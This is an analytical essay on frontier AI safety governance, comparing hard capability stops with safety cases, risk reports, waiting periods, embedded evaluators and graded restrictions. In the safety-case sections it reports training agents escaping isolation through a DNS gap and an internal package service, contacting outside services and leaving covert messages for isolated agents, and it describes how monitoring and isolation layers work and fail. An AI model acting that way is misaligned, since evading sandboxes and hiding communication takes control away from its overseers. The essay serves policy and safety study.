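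Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late because its staff wanted to improve their elicitation. The delay mattered little, but meeting the deadline would have made the evaluation worse. Anthropic found that the schedule made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But Anthropic said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer included a general commitment to pause if the company could not keep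 risks acceptably low.

In the announcement, Anthropic said that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether they had crossed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biological weapons as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and the results of an extensive laboratory trial were also ambiguous.

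Suppose a developer can no longer show that a model is safe enough once its ability passes level *L*, and can show that it is dangerous only once its ability passes level *H*. If *L* and *H* are close together, a single trigger works well. If they are far apart, a trigger at *L* will halt many models that may be harmless, while a trigger at *H* will let through dangerous models because nobody can prove the danger. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has said he was wrong to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to avoid serious risk and late enough to persuade the world to act.

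The biological rule worked inside the company despite the ambiguity. Anthropic's policy required it to activate its Level 3 safeguards even without proof that they were necessary, and it did so in May 2025. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to take similar precautions, but its case was weak because it could say only that it was unable to rule out a danger. Experiments with games about climate change suggest why this uncertainty matters. According to Mengesha, when players are uncertain where the threshold for catastrophe lies, they stop contributing to a common defence because each doubts that the others will contribute enough. This happens even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

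Anthropic said it could introduce the Level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost, so a false alarm would at worst have led to some unnecessary filters and security. At higher levels, the same uncertainty could have forced the company to halt development for a long time.

The wording of the thresholds has also kept changing. Version 3.0 set the new research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in overall AI capabilities, because readers could have read it as a doubling of researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Frequent corrections are normal for a new type of policy, but they make it hard to tell in advance exactly what would trigger a stop.

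### What the commitment did to planning and testing

Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the AI governance institute GovAI. He still thinks public commitments can push a company to improve its safeguards, and his experience at Anthropic convinced him that they work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable.

Karnofsky considers Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks a partial success. To achieve it, the company had to build filters into its products, deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partners on other platforms to use the same protections. Many of the people involved had other priorities, but they had a reason to cooperate because the policy made strong protection an official goal. Karnofsky believes the result was better than it would have been without the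 policy.

Staff generally understood the next level of safeguards to require protecting the model's weights against attackers backed by foreign governments. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to prepare in that time without a pause or something equally disruptive. Staff could try projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky also worries that the earlier emphasis on preventing theft of the weights had drawn attention away from less glamorous security work that would have helped against many other threats.

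The commitment also created an incentive to understate risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop development and badly damage its business. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company reached unreasonable conclusions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Williams and Freund identify the same perverse incentive and warn that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

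This problem is more specific than unreliable testing. A company testing its own model might become less willing to find danger if the finding would force it to stop, so a stricter penalty could lead to more missed stops. Karnofsky's account is evidence that this pressure existed, though it comes from an insider who had spent about a year arguing for the change. Another way to reduce the pressure would be to keep the penalty and let outsiders do the testing.

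Karnofsky also opposes a fixed commitment because he doubts that anyone could describe precisely in advance when a single company should pause. He thinks such a pause could be right in some circumstances, but those would depend on the available evidence, who would find it convincing and the political situation at the time. He fears that a company that stopped while the evidence was unclear would look alarmist and make later warnings less credible.

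### Separating brittleness from competition

Some of the reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0 have nothing to do with whether a fixed line can be accurate. One way to separate these from the rest is to ask which reasons would remain if the same rule applied to every developer.

| Reason for loosening the rule | Would it remain if the rule covered everyone? |
|---|---|
| Tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold | Yes |
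| Tests and safeguards chosen in advance go out of date | Yes |
| The cost of stopping gives a company a motive to find its model safe | Yes, unless outsiders do the testing |
| Companies can't protect model weights from the most capable attackers | Partly, since governments could help |
| A developer that stops alone falls behind | No |
| Governments have been slow to regulate AI | No |

The fourth reason is only partly convincing. In a report that Anthropic cites, the research organisation RAND describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from the national security community to meet it. A rule requiring that standard would halt development indefinitely even if every company obeyed it. A common rule would still make the weights easier to protect, because it would give governments a reason to help and reduce the number of rivals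 willing to steal them.

Williams and Freund consider competition the main justification for version 3.0, and the text of the policy supports them. Anthropic says that a "collective action problem" drove the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky, however, says the change was mainly about fixing flaws in the original design, and that poor prospects for regulation were not a new discovery.

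Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for cases where all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. So it remained willing to commit to stopping when competition wasn't an obstacle. Concerns about brittleness seem to have had less influence on that willingness than on how it would decide whether to stop. It now calls detailed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask for a convincing argument. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

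Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the escape clause, which by the second version of the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. But using the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its own model added little to the existing risk. The third option was to drop the commitment openly and explain why.

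They prefer the open change because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. But they also expect the change to increase the chance that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have sent a credible warning to the rest of the world, and they doubt a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. Their comparison covers only what one company can do by itself, so it doesn't count against a rule that binds every developer. They say Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

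Amodei's recent proposals show that someone can reject a pause and still support limits set in advance. He wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better successors. The delay to Anthropic's next training run, by contrast, was a matter of judgement. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called it a precaution and said no safety incident had prompted it.

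### How many mistakes a rule can afford

A hypothetical example shows the errors a hard stop can make. Suppose developers build 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the safe ones would, on average, correctly stop 8 models, wrongly stop 9 and miss 2. A stricter trigger that catches 95 percent of the dangerous models but halts 30 percent of the safe ones would, on average, correctly stop 9.5, wrongly stop 27 and miss 0.5.

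The stricter trigger avoids 1.5 missed stops but causes 18 more false stops. If a missed stop is *k* times as harmful as a false one, the total harm, in units of one false stop, is 9 + 2*k* for the original trigger and 27 + 0.5*k* for the stricter one. The stricter trigger does less harm only if *k* is greater than 12. This calculation leaves out the delay that correct stops would also cause.

The table adds two extreme policies, halting nothing and halting everything. Costs are in units of one false stop.

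| Policy | False stops | Missed stops | Cost if *k* = 5 | Cost if *k* = 50 | Cost if *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Halt nothing | 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Original trigger | 9 | 2 | 19 | 109 | 2,009 |
| Stricter trigger | 27 | 0.5 | 29.5 | 52 | 527 |
| Halt everything | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The original trigger is best when a missed stop is 5 times as bad as a false one, and the stricter trigger is best when a missed stop is 50 times as bad. Above 126 times, halting every model is better than relying on either version of the test. A supporter who puts the ratio at 1,000 therefore has no reason to wait for the test.

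So noise alone doesn't refute the case for hard stops, even though more than half the models halted by the original trigger were safe, as were almost three-quarters of those halted by the stricter one. Nobody knows the real percentages, but as Collman and colleagues argue, that uncertainty can itself be a reason for caution. Critics must also show either that false stops are very damaging or that people will abandon a rule that causes too many of them.

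### The cost of stopping and the loss of compliance

The premise about how much harm a false stop does comes from Amodei and Anthropic. If Amodei is right about lost cures and authoritarian rivals, a false stop is much worse than a few months of lost revenue, and the ratio *k* may be too low to justify a strict trigger.

Anthropic's argument about competitors also implies that stopping a dangerous model does less good. Suppose a stop prevents only a tenth of the expected harm because a rival soon builds something similar. In the illustrative example, the stricter trigger would then be worthwhile only if a missed stop were more than 120 times as bad as a false one, rather than 12 times. This is a strong objection to one company stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an effective international agreement.

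Mengesha argues that false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Karnofsky expects that employees who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, and that expensive rules with modest benefits could turn people against safety work in general. Even a correct stop can look like a false alarm, because if it halts a dangerous model before anyone uses it, nobody sees the disaster it prevented.

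Suppose the stricter trigger in the example frustrates developers so much that they abandon it after 50 models and then halt nothing. On average, they would make 13.5 false stops and 5.25 missed stops. If they kept the original trigger throughout, they would make only 9 false stops and 2 missed ones. The rule that looked safer would be worse in both respects, however bad a catastrophe was, so critics can make this argument without claiming that delay is especially harmful.

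Anthropic's history offers some support for the argument that companies will abandon fixed stops, but repeated false stops were not the reason. The expected cost of a pause was enough to make Anthropic drop its commitment before it reached the levels where pausing might have been most expensive. A law would prevent a company from dropping the rule on its own, although companies could still lobby legislators to weaken it. Mengesha notes that companies resist fixed triggers because they want to keep their freedom under competitive pressure. Critics who argue that companies won't comply with fixed stops therefore have to explain why a company that would abandon an expensive rule could be trusted to stop when the decision was entirely its own.

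## Safety cases, risk reports and waiting periods as alternatives

Critics of hard stops generally still want some check on a company's executives. They propose that developers justify each step with evidence, report regularly on the total risk, wait a fixed time before using a new model to build the next one, or let outsiders observe the work as it happens. These arrangements avoid some of the errors that hard stops cause, but most still need someone with the power to block a step.

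### Arguing for each step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" here means the system poses no unacceptable risk, so a developer doesn't have to prove that nothing can go wrong.

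A safety case covers a model in a particular setting, with particular safeguards and users, which answers the objection that risk depends on deployment. A developer would need one case for training a model in isolation and another for offering it to the public, and might succeed with only the first.

Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that is good at breaking into computers. A very short safety case might look like this:

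| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Continuing this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company |
| Argument, step 1 | The model can't reach the internet from its training environment |
| Evidence for step 1 | Three layers of isolation; strong models that tried to break out and failed |
| Argument, step 2 | If the model gets out anyway, the company will stop it before it does serious damage |
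| Evidence for step 2 | Monitoring of everything the model does; a control that cuts off its output within 35 seconds of an order |

The case is invented, but its evidence resembles what OpenAI described in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists three safety layers: sandboxes that limit a model's permissions, virtual machines, and a network boundary that cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

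A reviewer would look for the weakest step, and an incident at OpenAI exposed one. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. A 35-second cut-off would have shortened that delay very little, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI has since added blocking at two independent layers, and its software now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A good safety case makes this kind of repair easier because it shows which step the failure undermined.

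The strength of the case also depends on whether the barriers fail independently. If isolation fails in 2 percent of training runs and monitoring misses 5 percent of escapes, a model gets past both in 0.1 percent of runs. But if half of all escapes also disable the monitoring, the figure rises to about 1 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but OpenAI's agents did defeat two barriers through one weakness in July. They left messages for other agents, from which OpenAI had meant to isolate them, by writing files to an internal service that stores software components. They also reached the internet through that service.

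### A stop with a judged condition

A safety case shifts the burden of proof to developers, who have to wait until somebody accepts their argument that the system is safe. Slow evaluations then cause delays rather than causing developers to miss a necessary stop.

A safety case requirement is still a stop, with the same parts as any other. The trigger is the lack of an accepted case, the measurement is a review, and the developer may resume when the reviewer is satisfied. The main difference is that a person judges whether the condition is met instead of relying on a test result.

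Anthropic's 2025 rule on biological weapons already put the burden of proof on the company, but only about whether a model had the dangerous ability. A safety case can also rest on safeguards, so when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, the developer can argue that the model would be safe enough even if it had.

### OpenAI's proposal and its staged reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out on 28 September 2026, eight days after the escape through DNS. It proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

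OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

The proposal is broader than the company's existing rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the "Critical" level, whereas the proposal would require documentation for every frontier run of this type, whatever the model's test results. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi was unsure this would be enough but thought full implementation would be far better than current practice.

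In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company reviews a model as it moves from research to public use:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections | Checks before the stage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | None at this point |
| Internal deployment | Employees, with access to the internet, company messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily the company can monitor the model |
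| External deployment | Customers and the public, in many more settings | Alignment, filters and investigations of misuse | Wider safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models |

OpenAI advances a model only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company may halt training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. Before internal deployment, testers check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. They also replay records of work done with Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model behaves on realistic tasks. Finally, they assess whether a model that intends to cheat writes out that intention while reasoning, because this makes it easier to monitor.

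These reviews cover internal use, which rules that apply only to release do not. OpenAI describes the move from research to internal use as a major change in risk, because the model can then act directly on the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

### Who accepts the argument

The biggest weakness of a safety case is that it can be persuasive even when its evidence is poor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. The company relies on fixed tests, observations of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. A safety case for a new model has to assume something about how well these results carry over to unfamiliar situations, which is still a central research question.

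A benchmark threshold may be a crude guide to danger, but an outsider can see whether a model exceeded it. A long argument gives a reviewer who wants to approve the model more room to do so. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group can examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the board oversees the process. But the *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to reject the group's recommendations, so the organisation that wants to proceed also decides whether its own argument is good enough.

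Common standards might help. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards that include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to set up by early 2027. An agreed standard would make a weak safety case easier to recognise, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the company the power to reject one. A body founded by developers might also set the standard at a level they could comfortably meet.

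### Reporting the total risk

A safety case supports one decision, while a risk report covers everything a developer has in use. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced risk reports in version 3.0 of its policy and said the reports would quantify risk across all its deployed models. The same version added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals for the company's safety work.

Adding up the risk across models can reveal a danger that limits on individual models would miss. If ten models each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total is about 1 percent, though each might pass on its own. In a risk report, assessors can also describe a doubtful result as doubtful. They don't have to choose one ability in advance as the sign of danger, and they can take safeguards into account, which solves part of the problem of uneven capabilities.

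Anthropic has since adjusted the requirements. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects. The company must also brief the trust regularly. Version 3.3, in May, refined the rules for updates between regular reports when an individual model changes the risk assessment. The public version of at least the August 2026 report that Amodei cites is redacted, so people outside the company depend on these reviewers to check the redacted material.

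A risk report doesn't stop anything by itself. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy made clear that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, but this didn't oblige it to do so. Anthropic promised to delay only in certain competitive situations. Otherwise, a report of high risk would mainly put pressure on the company and give governments a reason to act.

A company could also satisfy the wording of a reporting requirement without being candid. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts anyone could write a requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law that is separate from the policy it treats as its own. He thinks risk reports work to the extent that companies follow the spirit of the exercise, and that otherwise the best anyone can do is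 notice that they haven't.

Anthropic's roadmap shows how easily a company can meet a weak goal. By April, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither achievement shows that the risk went down. Anthropic did replace the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the work itself, which should be a better test.

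But even an imperfect report gives critics something to check. thezvi says that reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have disclosed alarming or embarrassing facts about the companies, and he supports Amodei's call for independent audits. Zinner could point out the tension between Anthropic's two November statements about automated research only because the company had put both in writing. If a regulator could block a model based on such a report, the report would do much more than disclose information.

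### Amodei's five principles

Amodei would write several of these ideas into law. His November 2026 essay outlines five principles for legislation, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises what they would require:

1. Risk assessments: companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally.
2. Testing and auditing: independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that it considered unsafe.
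3. Embedded evaluators: outsiders would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. Speed limits: a powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop a more advanced one.
5. Pacing the frontier: companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei rejects a general pause, but the power to block unsafe models and the mandatory safety thresholds in his plan are both conditional stops. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already asked for part of this in June, when he wanted mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His plan combines stops for models that lack adequate protection with a delay that would apply even to models that seem safe.

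Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, so states could go further in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, responded to the essay by pointing out that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft. The draft would have restricted the government's power to block models unless they posed a danger of imminent catastrophe. Bullock said he would change his mind about the company if it put serious effort into passing the laws Amodei describes.

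### How a waiting period works

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks current models can't build their successors without human involvement, but that future models may soon be able to. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The waiting period would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and give people time to study a new model before it helps build another.

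Anthropic has adopted its own shorter waiting period, which bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. The proposed legal wait would be four to six times as long, and a qualified agency could extend it.

A waiting period is a temporary and limited hard stop. It begins when a developer finishes a new frontier model, forbids one use of that model, and ends on a known date unless the agency extends it. Because nobody has to show that the model has a dangerous ability, a waiting period gives slow evaluators some time and also works when capabilities arrive in an unexpected order. The agency uses judgement mainly when it decides whether to extend the wait.

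The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model would have sped up the work. If a company needs 120 days to build each model and the wait simply adds to this, a 60-day wait makes the cycle 50 percent longer and a 90-day wait 75 percent longer. But the company can keep using its older model during the wait. If the new model would double the speed of research, 60 days of work with the old one achieve as much as 30 days with the new one, so the company loses only 30 days from a 60-day wait.

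| Waiting period | Cycle if no research happens during the wait | Cycle if the older model works at half the speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 120 days | 120 days |
| 14 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 127 days (6% longer) |
| 60 days | 180 days (50% longer) | 150 days (25% longer) |
| 90 days | 210 days (75% longer) | 165 days (37.5% longer) |

The wait would barely delay research if the new model were only slightly better than the old one. If the new model made research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would set research back 54 days, because the work done during the wait would have taken only six days with the new model. The rule therefore delays research most when AI is accelerating its own development the most, as Amodei's comparison with a control rod suggests it should.

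The difference grows over several generations. Suppose each model halves the time needed to build the next, so that successive models take 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days. A company would finish all five in about 233 days. Adding a 60-day wait to each would increase this to about 533 days. But once building a model takes less time than the wait, the company might use an older model to build several new ones while the earlier ones were still waiting. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to allow that.

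### Objections to waiting

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks 60 to 90 days is too short. According to Common Dreams, he told TechCrunch that Amodei's policies would let the industry come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in them would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The example above partly supports him, since even with the wait, the last of the five models takes 67.5 days, compared with 180 for the first.

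Yoon's objection could support a longer wait, or one whose length depends on what evaluators find. The power to extend the wait partly allows for this. But an agency would need evidence to justify an extension, and it would face the same difficulties with testing as the developers.

The exemption for safety work creates another problem. Without it, safety researchers would lose their best tool during the time the wait was supposed to give them. But some research, such as a better method for making models follow instructions, may make models safer and also makes them more useful for building a successor. If the company decides which projects qualify, it can continue much of its research by calling it safety work. The exemption would be harder to abuse if an outsider could see what the model was doing.

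Competition limits how long one company can wait. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Three 60-day waits that each caused a full 60 days of delay would use up about six months of that lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests they would slow down somewhat, because they learn a lot from American models. A legal waiting period would affect every company in the United States, which may be why Amodei is willing to ask for a much longer wait than Anthropic observes on its own.

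Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who would have power over it, according to Freedom Bunker. He also expects established companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out. A waiting period with a fixed length is less open to these problems than most regulation, because officials don't choose when it starts or whom it covers. His criticism applies more strongly to extensions of the period and to the power to block a model.

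### Outsiders inside the company

Embedded evaluators could help with all of these arrangements. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

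Someone present during training can start looking for problems before the model is finished, which reduces the delay in evaluations. They may also notice that a safety case leaves out a relevant incident, or that an exemption for safety research covers work with a different purpose. They can do this without having predicted which capability will turn out to be dangerous.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive saved versions of models in training, source code, training data and details of monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. What each organisation gets depends on its assignment, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

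| Evaluator | Assignment | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
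| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

This access is useful but falls short of the pledge. The assignments are temporary, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although Amodei had listed that first among an embedded evaluator's duties. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI employee, said he saw outside auditors still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

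The publication rules let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired thought the arrangement would still make it easy for the company to hide things.

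thezvi attributes the gap to the cost and inconvenience of protecting trade secrets, and thinks it affects Anthropic as well. OpenAI presents the current assessments as a first phase. It intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027, including information about how test results affect decisions to release a model. Whether that follows will depend on OpenAI, since the company and each evaluator have to agree on the scope.

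These assignments give some idea of how long careful evaluation takes. Transluce's six weeks would fit within a 60-day waiting period, but Apollo's four months would exceed even a 90-day one, and Anthropic's 14 days would be too short for either assignment. Continuous access could shorten the work, because evaluators would already know the systems when a new model was ready. They would still need somebody to act on their findings, because the pledges don't give them a veto.

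### Restrictions that rise with the risk

There are options between halting a model and leaving it alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already has graded requirements at its "High" and "Critical" levels. An adaptive scheme would add more steps and change them as evidence came in. The steps might range from closer monitoring, through limits on access or a longer waiting period, to a full halt.

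Intermediate restrictions are attractive when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that halting a model costs 1 unit and removes all the risk, while stronger monitoring and access limits cost 0.1 and remove 70 percent of it. If a catastrophe would cost 50 units, the best choice is to add nothing when the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.3 percent, to use the intermediate measures between 0.3 and 6 percent, and to halt above 6 percent. Many models in the zone of ambiguity might fall into the middle range. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, however, halting is best above 0.3 percent, which leaves a much narrower range for intermediate measures.

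OpenAI proposed a movable limit of this type on 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei's essay. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes two principles. The industry would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit as confidence in safety techniques grew or as people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

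OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set the thresholds. Lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The measure's advantages are that it changes gradually and doesn't depend on a list of dangerous skills. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

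An adjustable rule is less likely to go out of date, but a company or government under pressure could adjust it in the wrong direction. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow, while the November proposal would also let limits rise. Tightening the rules immediately when there is evidence of risk, and requiring outside approval to loosen them, could reduce the danger. False alarms would then take longer to correct, so the scheme would keep some of the drawbacks of a hard stop.

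Incidents can also decide which level applies. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill in July 2026 that would require AI companies to report incidents to the American government and to prepare a formal response, which could range from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Lieu cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill. The Commerce Department had wanted to delay their release because of their hacking abilities, and had resorted to an export law to do so.

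## Can evaluations give a verdict in time?

A stop that depends on a capability test works only if testers finish before the developer takes the next step. Safety cases and government powers to block a model have the same weakness. Good tests take months to build and run, and models often outgrow them soon afterwards. Reaching a verdict also takes longer because testers never know whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently.

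### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with risky laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but had to work out everything else themselves, including which materials they needed.

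The five tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core ones. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, or from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

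The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation suggests that raising that chance to 90 percent would take about 900 people.

Completing the core tasks is much easier than releasing a weapon, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate exercises. But suppose a regulator used completing them as a stand-in for releasing a weapon, and applied Karnofsky's threshold of a 10 percent chance of success. The pooled estimate for the core tasks is a 1.32-fold improvement with AI, and its range is 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6 percent who succeeded without AI, that range gives a success rate of 4.6 to 15.5 percent, so it is unclear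 whether the success rate with AI would reach the threshold even on these easier tasks.

The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last week. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because tools are improving and people are getting better at using them. A regulator who had waited for this trial would have received an uncertain answer about models that developers had already replaced.

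The trial is still useful as a check on quicker tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A regulator looking only at those results would have seen a large effect, even though the laboratory trial could not confirm any effect on its main measure.

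### Tests that wear out

Quicker tests stop being informative once models score near the top. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its safety testing, describes several replacements. OpenAI retired two hacking tests that had become too easy and is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat.

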